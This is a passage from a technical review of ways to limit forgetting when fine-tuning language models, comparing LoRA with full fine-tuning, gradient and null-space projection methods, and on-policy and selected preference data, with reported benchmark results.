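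The two results are consistent because the LoRA model had learned little and so had little to forget. Forgetting here means the drop from a task's accuracy just after training on it to its final accuracy, averaged over the first three of the four tasks. Adding three-quarters of this drop to the final average accuracy gives the average accuracy just after each task, which is about 79 percent for full fine-tuning and 60 percent for LoRA. Always guessing the more common label would also score about 60 percent on these tests.

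Pandey also found that forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95 percent of the parameters were frozen, whether or not the trainable part was low-rank. This suggests that freezing matters more than rank. But the comparison didn't control for how much the models learned, so it doesn't show that freezing reduces forgetting when models learn the same amount.

Tuning the learning rate can also change which method seems to learn better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning for training a small classifier to recognise unsafe prompts. At the original learning rates, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate, and the equivalence test was inconclusive. When the rate was chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.5 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1 percent, and the two were equivalent within 1 point over 15 seeds each. The variation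 between LoRA runs also fell by two-thirds.

Such controls are uncommon. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that propose or compare adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented tuning each method's learning rate over at least three values on separate validation data, and only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and the main method it was compared with.

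### How LoRA compares with other adapters

Li and colleagues then ran their own comparison of six adapter methods, with tuned learning rates and three seeds. It covered eight settings in supervised training of language models and four in image generation, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of the 12. The differences were sometimes large. Training Llama-3.1-8B on code raised its loss on encyclopedia text by 0.011 nats per token with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA. PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on one coding test but about a point lower on the other, so the additional forgetting came with little additional learning.

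This is a good reason to prefer plain LoRA to most of its variants when retention matters, but it is not evidence about full fine-tuning, which the comparison did not include. With the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, however, LoRA got its best maths score at a high learning rate, and it then forgot more than any of the other five methods.

In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of maths, translation and instructions in Hausa, updating one group of feed-forward matrices either directly or through LoRA. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. LoRA did better than direct training on the mixture (4.8 against 5.6) but worse on encyclopedia text (19.6 against 16.6) and code (5.8 against 3.6).

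The adapters had rank 896, the highest these matrices allow, so they could represent every update available to direct training. The different outcomes must therefore come from the path training took or from its settings. A penalty that spread each update more evenly over its directions improved LoRA's results to 4.5 on the mixture and 14.7 on the encyclopedia text. Both results were better than direct training's, although direct training still did better on code.

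Very small adapters preserved performance on the old text well, with an encyclopedia perplexity of about 13, but only because they failed to learn the training mixture. Their perplexity on that mixture was between 9.7 and 11.5, about twice that of LoRA. Sawada and Goyal ran direct training only once, so the size of its advantage in retention is uncertain.

LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that performance on the original domain dropped substantially under plain LoRA, and that adding a penalty recovered about 4 points of the drop. In preference training, Yuan's 30-point routing loss came from a rank-8 adapter applied to a quarter of the layers.

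### GRPO without a KL penalty

The 2023 PPO study did not test full fine-tuning without a KL penalty. Rottman and colleagues have since done so for RL with verifiable rewards, using GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems. They also trained the models with LoRA at six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

Removing the penalty made little difference to accuracy. The figures below are averages over the six ranks, and a positive number means the runs without the penalty did better.

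| Model | School maths (points) | Harder maths (points) | Graduate-level science (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.04 | −0.10 | +2.19 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +1.49 | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.20 | −0.17 | +0.84 |

Only the science questions test an ability far from the training data, and they are a weak test of it. The scores are consistent with a set of 198 four-option questions. With that many questions, a model that scores 30 percent has a standard error of 3.3 points. Many of the runs also scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The tables don't include scores from before training, so they show that the penalty made little difference, but not whether the models forgot anything with or without it.

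Divergence rose with rank in all three families. It was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. There was no matching change in accuracy, so the increase would not have been visible from benchmark scores alone.

For Gemma, Rottman and colleagues also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA's divergence stayed about ten times lower with or without a penalty, and its final reward was just under 4 in both cases. Full fine-tuning reached a reward of 3 with the penalty and collapsed to zero without it. These results appear to support Sun and colleagues' conjecture that the adapter restrains the policy more than the penalty does.

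But Rottman and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for both methods. The best rate for full fine-tuning is roughly a tenth of the best rate for adapters, so the collapse may show only that the rate was too high for full fine-tuning. A full fine-tuning run at 5 × 10⁻⁷ would test this. They also ran each setting with just one seed for 300 steps, and they present the results as preliminary.

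### A regression under full fine-tuning

Verma reports a more direct loss of ability, again from verifiable-reward RL. Training Qwen3-14B on maths with full fine-tuning cut its score on AIME competition problems from 45.8 to 22.2 percent when the model was allowed to reason at length before answering. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA on 4-bit weights scored 46.7 percent, and one trained to imitate a stronger model scored 47.5 percent, both indistinguishable from the starting model's score. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA reached 52.5 percent, but its larger size makes that score hard to compare with the others.

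Verma also measured how far the weights had moved. Full fine-tuning changed the feed-forward matrices by about a thousandth of their size, roughly seven times as much as LoRA did. Model size and training length could also explain the difference, because the measurement compares a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps with a 32-billion-parameter one after 100.

According to Verma, the damage came from changes to the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Full fine-tuning altered both layers, while the LoRA runs left them unchanged. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two layers changed less, relative to their size, than the rest of the network did. Repeating the full fine-tuning run with both layers frozen would settle the question at little expense. If the score didn't drop, developers could get the same protection without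 using LoRA.

The AIME drop is too large to be scoring noise, but the three or four seeds behind each score appear to be repeated tests of one checkpoint, so we can't tell from them how much a second training run would differ. The full fine-tuning run also trained for twice as many steps as the 14-billion-parameter LoRA run, and Verma did not compare the two at equal gains. Part of the loss may be suppression, since Verma warns that the same checkpoint can look fine when long reasoning is switched off. The result is a good reason to test for such losses after full fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that LoRA would prevent them while achieving the same gains.

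### Comparing at matched gain

A developer who can afford both methods can settle the question for a particular model and dataset.

1. Choose one measure of gain other than the training reward, such as the win rate over the reference model on held-out prompts, with a check on response length. Choose the retention tests and acceptable losses before training as well.
2. Train with each method at four or more learning rates, spaced by a factor of about three. Start the LoRA range roughly ten times higher. Both ranges should extend well below the rate that gives the most gain, because the gentler runs are the ones that earlier comparisons left out. Keep the data, batch size and KL penalty the same, and save checkpoints along the way.
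3. Plot every checkpoint, with gain on one axis and retention on the other. For each method, discard any checkpoint that another one beats on both.
4. Compare the remaining curves at the gain the product needs. If only one method reaches that gain within the acceptable losses, the choice is made.
5. Repeat the chosen setting for each method with new seeds and fresh test items. The best of thirty checkpoints owes something to luck, and the method with more checkpoints has had more chances to be lucky.

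Suppose that a sweep produced these invented results, in which the loss is the average drop on the retention tests.

| Method | Learning rate | Win rate (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 0.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 61 | 1.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 5.0 |
| LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 55 | 0.6 |
| LoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 1.6 |
| LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 3.0 |

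Compared only at each method's highest win rate, LoRA has learned less and forgotten less than full fine-tuning. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring points allows a comparison at equal gain. At a win rate of 60 percent, full fine-tuning loses about 1.3 points and LoRA 1.6. At 64 percent, full fine-tuning loses 3.6 and LoRA 3.0. The better method therefore depends on how much gain the developer wants. Differences this small would need many test items to confirm, and each ability needs its own plot.

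The comparison should also cover all the planned training, since LoRA lost its advantage when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on several tasks in a row. For example, a developer who plans three rounds of preference training should compare the models after the third round.

If the two methods perform equally well, LoRA is preferable because it is cheaper. Sun and colleagues needed two GPUs for PPO with LoRA, compared with eight for full fine-tuning. A developer who cannot afford full fine-tuning should still sweep LoRA's learning rate and measure retention at each setting, because the lowest learning rate that reaches the required gain will often cause the least forgetting.

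## Keeping updates out of the directions that existing abilities use

A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones. Developers can also restrict the directions themselves by estimating which ones an existing ability depends on and confining training to the rest.

### Removing part of a gradient

Suppose that a model has two weights and that an old ability depends only on the first, so the protected direction is (1, 0). The gradient of the preference loss is (3, 4). Its component along the protected direction is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and projection subtracts that component:

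$$(3, 4) - 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$$

The gradient's length falls 20 percent, from 5 to 4. At a fixed learning rate, progress on the new task falls further, to 64 percent (16/25), because the first-order improvement is proportional to the squared length. Cutting the learning rate to 64 percent instead would slow progress equally, but the step would be proportional to (1.92, 2.56), which still changes the first weight.

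Projection removes an update's component along a protected direction regardless of its sign, so it also discards changes that would have improved the old ability. Some older methods therefore change an update only when it would increase the loss on the old task.

### When two goals share a direction

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, works out what happens when safety and an existing ability overlap. The account is purely theoretical and concerns a model's internal vectors, not its weights. Training may shift these vectors by a distance of at most $B$, which stands in for the KL penalty. Let $v$ be the direction of length 1 that increases safety fastest, and $P_C$ the projection onto the subspace that affects the chosen abilities. Young defines the tax rate as

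$$\tau = \|P_C\, v\|^2$$

and shows that the largest safety gain that leaves those abilities unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. In the two-weight example the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so τ is 0.36 and $\sqrt{1-\tau}$ is 0.8, the same 80 percent. When τ is near 0, almost the whole gain is free. At intermediate values developers have to trade one goal against the other, and when τ is near 1 they can hardly improve safety without also changing the ability.

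Some overlap may be accidental, because a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. Young expects accidental overlap to shrink in larger models. Other overlap may come from what the tasks have in common. Persuasion and manipulation both require modeling what the reader believes, so training against manipulation might weaken persuasive writing in models of any size.

Young describes a τ near 1 as meaning that every safety gain reduces ability, but that is true only if the two directions are opposed. If they coincide, safety and ability rise together under Young's formula. τ is a square, so it is the same in both cases. It measures how much progress would be lost through projection, not how much harm ordinary training would do.

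### Projection during safety training

The safety-training study by Sun and colleagues turns this idea into a method called OGPSA.

1. Take 200 examples of helpful responses and 200 examples that contrast true answers with invented ones.
2. Calculate the average gradient on a small batch from each set.
3. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1. Keep the first, subtract from the second whatever lies along the first, and drop the second if almost nothing remains.
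4. At every training step, subtract from the safety gradient its components along these directions.
5. Recalculate the directions every 5 steps in DPO, or every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

The training data consisted of 10,000 safety examples in which the preferred response was a refusal. The baselines were plain training, averaging the weights from before and after training, LoRA, and mixing in 10,000 general examples. The results below are for DPO on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

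| Training | Resistance to jailbreaks | Instruction following (%) | General knowledge (%) | Short factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO, averaged weights | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 0.6 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 |

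OGPSA lost part of the safety gain but kept most of the instruction following. The averaged model followed instructions about as well but was nearly 13 points less resistant to jailbreaks. Since averaging shrinks the whole update, this is some evidence that OGPSA does more than make the model change less. But Sun and colleagues report no plain DPO run at a lower learning rate, which would test this more directly. They also trained LoRA at 100 times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, and a ratio nearer ten might have been fairer to LoRA.

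The summary figure for OGPSA exaggerates its benefit. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OGPSA raised the "average gain" from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. This figure averages relative changes over ten benchmarks, and about 86 percent of the improvement comes from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. The increase in instruction following on the same model, from 51.9 to 64.0 percent, is better evidence that OGPSA helps.

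It is also unclear what the protected directions represent. In supervised training, using 200 school maths problems brought accuracy on short factual questions back up from 0.8 to 3.4 percent, about as much as using the examples of true answers did. Any set of ordinary questions with answers may protect the model's tendency to answer, which training on refusals would otherwise suppress. In that case, OGPSA may be preventing excessive refusals more than preserving knowledge.

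The gradient of the old loss also isn't a good guide to where an ability is fragile, since it is close to zero near a minimum. Once training has done some damage, the gradient begins to point along the damaged directions, which may be why the refresh matters so much. Without the refresh, DPO on Qwen left accuracy on the factual questions at 1.5 percent, no better than plain DPO. Refreshing every 5 steps kept it at 3.4 percent.

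### Leaving a layer's outputs unchanged

The alternative is to protect what a layer computes. If the columns of $K$ are the inputs that a layer receives on general prompts, an update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W K = 0$ leaves its outputs on them exactly as they were:

$$(W + \Delta W)K = WK$$

The directions orthogonal to every input in $K$ form its null space. For example, if every protected input to a layer is a multiple of (1, 0), the update can change the layer's response to the second component in any way without changing its output on those inputs.

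Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this approach to GRPO, with rewards from a safety classifier. They record layer inputs on 1,000 examples of instructions, maths and code, find the directions in which those inputs are close to zero, and project every gradient onto those directions. Their method, NSPO, uses no KL penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of harmful requests in one test from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, while accuracy on a set of competition maths problems stayed at about 75 percent. Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty preserved the model's general abilities but improved safety much less. Removing the penalty made the model safer but reduced its abilities more.

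NSPO took 102 seconds per step, compared with 94 for GRPO without a penalty and 129 with one. Protecting more examples preserved more ability but reduced the safety gain, because it leaves a smaller null space.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) later tested NSPO on four models as a baseline for its own method, with less encouraging results. General abilities survived, but the average success rate of harmful requests hardly changed on three of the models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, it went from 4.59 to 4.68 percent. On the fourth, Qwen3-4B, it fell from 2.87 to 1.18 percent. Li and colleagues used different scoring and had little reason to tune a competing method, so this does not refute the original result. But on the three models where safety hardly changed, the survival of general abilities is little evidence that NSPO protects them.

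### Building the restriction into an adapter

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) apply the same restriction to LoRA in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*. They want to protect reasoning that a model learned through RL with verifiable rewards when developers later teach it something else by supervised fine-tuning. They have not tested the method in preference training.

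They first run the model on reasoning problems and record the inputs to each layer they plan to adapt. They then find the directions that together account for 99 percent of the squared length of those inputs and set them aside. The remaining directions form the columns of a fixed matrix $N$, and the adapter becomes

$$\Delta W = B\,C\,N^{\top}$$

Training changes only $B$ and $C$. An ordinary adapter responds to an input $x$ through the products $a_i \cdot x$. Here every $a_i$ must lie in the approximate null space, so these products stay small on reasoning inputs however $B$ and $C$ change.

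Unlike gradient projection, Null-Basis LoRA works with any optimiser because the restriction is part of the adapter. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which can undo a projection. For instance, the gradient (4, −3) is perpendicular to (3, 4), but Adam's first step would be proportional to (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (3, 4).

The approach needs enough unused directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the approximate null space averaged 34 percent of the dimensions for attention inputs and between 29 and 45 percent for feed-forward inputs, though it was smaller in later layers. Fang and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on maths, then fine-tuned it separately on eight commonsense tasks and one tool-use task. The table gives averages over the nine runs.

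| Method | New task (%) | Maths afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 84.7 | 13.9 |
| LoRA that only starts in the null space | 83.6 | 55.0 |
| LoRA with replay | 84.5 | 60.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, projected at every step | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| Null-Basis LoRA | 84.6 | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning on the commonsense tasks with ordinary LoRA cut maths accuracy from 63.8 percent to an average of 8.3 percent. Null-Basis LoRA learned the new tasks equally well, so learning less doesn't explain how it retained maths ability. It was also 6.3 times faster than full fine-tuning with updates projected at every step, and it needed less than half the memory.

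Some of the loss under ordinary LoRA probably comes from suppressing abilities rather than erasing them. After training on one commonsense task, accuracy on school maths fell from 84 percent to exactly zero. The model seems more likely to have stopped writing out its working than to have forgotten arithmetic. After the tool-use task, accuracy on the main maths test was still 58 percent. The main comparison gives only one result per method, so it doesn't show how much maths ability a gentler LoRA run would have kept.

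The exclusion is only approximate. Excluding the directions that hold 99 percent of the squared length of reasoning inputs still leaves a typical input with about a tenth of its length in the trainable directions. Surprisingly, a threshold of 80 percent, which leaves about 45 percent of the length, preserved reasoning almost as well, while 75 percent often failed badly. Perhaps most of the protection comes from blocking a few dominant directions that nearly all inputs share.

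### What the protected sample misses

A restriction estimated from one set of prompts is not guaranteed to preserve performance on others. Fang and colleagues estimated the restriction for the 3-billion-parameter model from a single set of maths problems. Accuracy on three other maths tests stayed within half a point of its earlier level. On science and technology questions, the test least like the protected sample, it fell from 65.9 to 63.6 percent after one of the new tasks. This was the largest drop under the restriction, but it was small compared with the 24 points lost with ordinary LoRA.

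Sample size matters less. Null-Basis LoRA worked about as well with 64 examples as with 512, but one run with 32 lost 14 points of maths accuracy.

The restriction also applies to each layer separately. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) splits the change in a layer's output into a part caused by its new weights and a part caused by changes in its inputs. A null-space restriction controls only the first part. If it held exactly in every trained layer, the protected inputs would reach each later layer unchanged, and the second part would also be zero. Because it holds only approximately, small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

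### Directions that move during training

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that avoiding sensitive directions at the start of fine-tuning isn't enough. They study how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, which is the reverse of the problem here, but the mathematics applies to other abilities.

Take two weights that start at zero, with the old ability depending on $w_1$ and a new loss of $w_2 + w_1 w_2$. The gradient is $(w_2,\; 1 + w_1)$, which at the start is (0, 1), so training seems to leave $w_1$ alone. But as $w_2$ falls, the first component of the gradient becomes negative and $w_1$ begins to rise. After a short training time $t$,

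$$w_2 \approx -t, \qquad w_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}t^2$$

If the old loss grows with the square of $w_1$, the damage grows with $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training when the new loss has the right kind of curvature. Their experiments test whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't test the fourth-power law.

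The law describes training that starts out harmless but is not kept that way. Removing the first component at every step would keep $w_1$ at zero, so OGPSA and the null-space methods avoid this problem. However, Springer and colleagues also point out that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, which could still affect these methods. This is consistent with OGPSA's failure when its directions are not refreshed. Null-Basis LoRA never updates its directions and still worked, perhaps because layer inputs change more slowly than gradients when the outputs of earlier layers stay nearly fixed.

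### When projection is worth trying

Developers should try a lower learning rate first, because it takes no extra work to implement and restrains updates in every direction, including those that matter for abilities nobody thought to sample. Projection is worth trying when a sweep of learning rates shows that achieving the required gain does too much damage to an ability that developers can name and collect examples of. The routing task in Yuan's study would be a natural candidate, since its single narrow format is easy to sample.

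Before adopting OGPSA, developers can measure how much the new gradient overlaps with the reference gradients, which takes a few extra gradient calculations at several points during a trial run. If there is almost no overlap, projection will change little. If nearly all of the new gradient lies along the reference gradients, projection will stop the model learning, and it is better to relax the protection or accept some loss of existing abilities.

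OGPSA lengthened a supervised run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours. Each protected direction also has one number per model weight, which takes about 15 gigabytes for a 7.6-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, so protecting dozens of abilities separately would need a lot of memory. For developers who already use LoRA, Null-Basis LoRA takes less compute to try, since it needs only one pass over a few hundred examples before training. Restricting it to the attention layers cut average accuracy on the commonsense tasks from 85 to 66 percent, so it is better to adapt the feed-forward layers as well.

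## Choosing training data that cause less drift

Penalties, adapters and projections all restrain the update that the training data produce. Developers can also choose data that cause less drift to begin with. They can train on responses the model wrote itself, leave out preference pairs that do more harm than good, or mix in data that exercise the model's old abilities.

### Why a model's own samples move it less

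Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time, with a short paragraph in 30 percent of its responses, a list in 9 percent and a formal proof in 1 percent. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model and makes the correct ones more likely. If it only removes the wrong answers, the three correct forms keep their proportions and rise to 75, 22.5 and 2.5 percent. The reverse KL from the starting model is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats.

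Now suppose that developers use supervised fine-tuning on answers from another model, which always writes formal proofs. The trained model is again right every time, but the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. More generally, if $S$ is the set of correct responses, any policy $q$ that gives only correct ones satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)$$

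The last term is the same for every such policy. The first term is zero only if the policy keeps the relative probabilities of correct responses the same as in the starting model.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) builds on this identity to prove that, among the policies that solve a task, policy-gradient training converges to the one closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a class of policies that doesn't strictly include neural networks.

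The argument carries over only partly to preference training. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so without a KL penalty the policy that maximizes reward gives only the top-scoring response, however rare it was at the start. Sampling from the model still slows movement toward that policy, because a response that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts is seldom sampled and reinforced, but it doesn't determine where the model ends up after a long run.

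### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained some models using RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning. The supervised responses for maths and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

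One study trained dozens of models with RL and supervised fine-tuning, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on old benchmarks. As RL improved the new task, the old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a loss of old abilities, and in maths even small gains came with sharp losses. For the language models, the lowest learning rate tried with either method was 10⁻⁵, so supervised runs with lower rates might have done better.

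To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train about 500 times per method. It first learned a digit task and a clothing task, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies were equally good. Forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting on the clothing task with an $R^2$ of 0.96, regardless of the training method. Lambert quotes this figure. For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The theorem concerns reverse KL, which predicted forgetting almost as well when measured on the digits, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

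Other tests suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. A network given supervised training on the digit labels that minimised KL forgot less than one trained with RL. On the chemistry task, models trained with GRPO, or with a simpler method that only reinforces the model's own correct answers, retained old abilities well. Models trained with SimPO on right and wrong answers from other models forgot about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

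### How fresh the samples need to be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models, again with verifiable rewards. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss in performance on the others, so a negative loss means that the other tasks improved. The responses used for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

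| Model and new task | Supervised: gain (points) | Supervised: loss (points) | GRPO: gain (points) | GRPO: loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
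| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6 percent to zero after supervised training on the puzzles, but was 42.0 percent after RL. The drop to zero looks more like suppression of the model's conversational abilities than the loss of all of them. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

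Training on the model's own samples was not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's text and 0.3 when trained with GRPO. But when the researchers generated new samples before each pass through the prompts, Qwen models learned as much as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and forgot little or nothing.

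The failure of the old samples is surprising, since correct samples from the starting model already have the right proportions. Repeated training on a few fixed texts may teach the model their exact wording. If a 300-token response has an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, a model that learns to repeat it word for word has moved 150 nats from the starting model. Fresh samples vary in wording, so training doesn't repeatedly reinforce any single version. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

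### Evidence that the source of the text matters less

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, object that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because RL and supervised fine-tuning also differ in their objectives. They instead used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every token, and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

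Llama models trained for medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks reached a best accuracy of 72 percent with text written by the student and 73 percent with text written by the teacher. The learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the text did. With either source, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but fell by 11 to 14 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every learning rate.

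These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if what matters most is the model that the student is trained to match. In distillation, that is the same teacher whatever text is used. In the other comparisons, the source of the text also determines what the model is trained towards. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) offers some theoretical support. If forgetting grows with KL, a badly matched teacher adds forgetting even when the student is trained on its own samples. Distillation may also work better than supervised fine-tuning at low learning rates. Piskorz and colleagues reached top accuracy at their lower rate, while Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning at a low rate did not reach its target.

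Other studies have also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than the 0.96 figure. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.27. Pooling tasks probably weakened the correlation, because KL was about 20 times as high on the puzzles as on instruction following for similar amounts of forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative on a biomedical dataset, though with only six runs per model and task. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found that two models with nearly identical drift retained 83 and 95 percent of their earlier performance. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it can't replace tests of the old abilities.

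Models trained with reinforcement learning can forget too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained an image-reading model on five tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59 percent, measured just after training on each task, to 48 percent after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 63 to 40 percent.

### Who should write DPO pairs

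*DCRM* (2025), a study of preference data, notes that the original DPO proposal was to sample both responses from the reference model. But the loss works with any pair of texts. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage, because developers can train on responses from other models.

Such pairs probably cause more drift than pairs the model writes itself, but for DPO this is an inference. The closest evidence is the SimPO result, which covers one task and uses a loss with no reference model. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train DPO on both kinds of pair until the gains were equal and then compare how well each model kept its old abilities.

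Training on responses the model already tends to produce may cause less drift because it changes the model's outputs directly. If a model gives a bad response 20 percent of the time, making that response less likely improves what users see. But if the model would almost never write either response in a pair, changing the ratio of their probabilities has no direct effect on its outputs. Any effect comes through the shared weights, and the loss doesn't measure whether that effect is good. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this problem in a model that adjusts sound settings. At low β, DPO often broke the required output format. GRPO preserved the format because every violation appeared in the model's own samples and was penalized.

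A model can improve more from fixed preference pairs than from pairs of its own samples. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own pairs and 3.1 from fixed ones. Zephyr-7B, which started with a much lower win rate, gained 5.6 points from its own pairs and 12.7 from fixed ones. After that round on fixed pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and 3.0 from more fixed ones. A weak model may first need to train on better text than it can write. The study did not measure forgetting.

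*InCo-DPO* (2025) tested a compromise in which the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained. This gave worse results than sampling both responses from the model being trained, even after removing pairs in which the stronger model's response had the lower reward.

For most developers, the practical option is to work in batches, where they sample several responses per prompt, rank them with a reward model, train on the best and worst as a pair, and sample again. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, so developers don't need to draw new samples at every step. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that refreshing the samples once per pass through the data may be enough, although its experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

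### Leaving out risky pairs

Developers who have to use existing preference pairs can still choose among them. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues score each pair by its risk and train on the 5 percent with the lowest scores. Their method, BALIGN, combines three features and needs only one pass of the reference model over the data.

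- **Reference margin.** This is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response under the reference model, minus that of the rejected one. A large positive margin means that the model already prefers the chosen response and has little to learn. A large negative one means that training has to overturn a strong preference. For Llama, the score treats a positive margin as three times as risky as a negative one of the same size.
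- **Length difference.** DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens. If every token in both responses has a log-ratio of 0.01, a 300-token response beats a 100-token one by 2 nats whatever their quality.
- **Similarity to general data.** This measures how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of a sample of general tasks, giving more weight to rarer words.

Kim and colleagues tested each feature by sorting the pairs into fifths and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. The average loss on five general benchmarks rose from 0.08 points in the fifth with the lowest margin risk to 3.48 in the fifth with the highest. For length, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19. Forgetting was about the same in the fifths with the most and least similar vocabulary, although the researchers had expected similarity to cause interference. The gain on preferences fell from 3.8 to 1.7 points as similarity increased,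 so this feature mainly identifies pairs from which the model learns little.

They then compared the selected 5 percent with the full dataset and with a random 5 percent, using DPO with full fine-tuning. Gain here means the increase in the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Model and preference | All pairs: loss | All pairs: gain | Random 5%: loss | Random 5%: gain | Selected 5%: loss | Selected 5%: gain |
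|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
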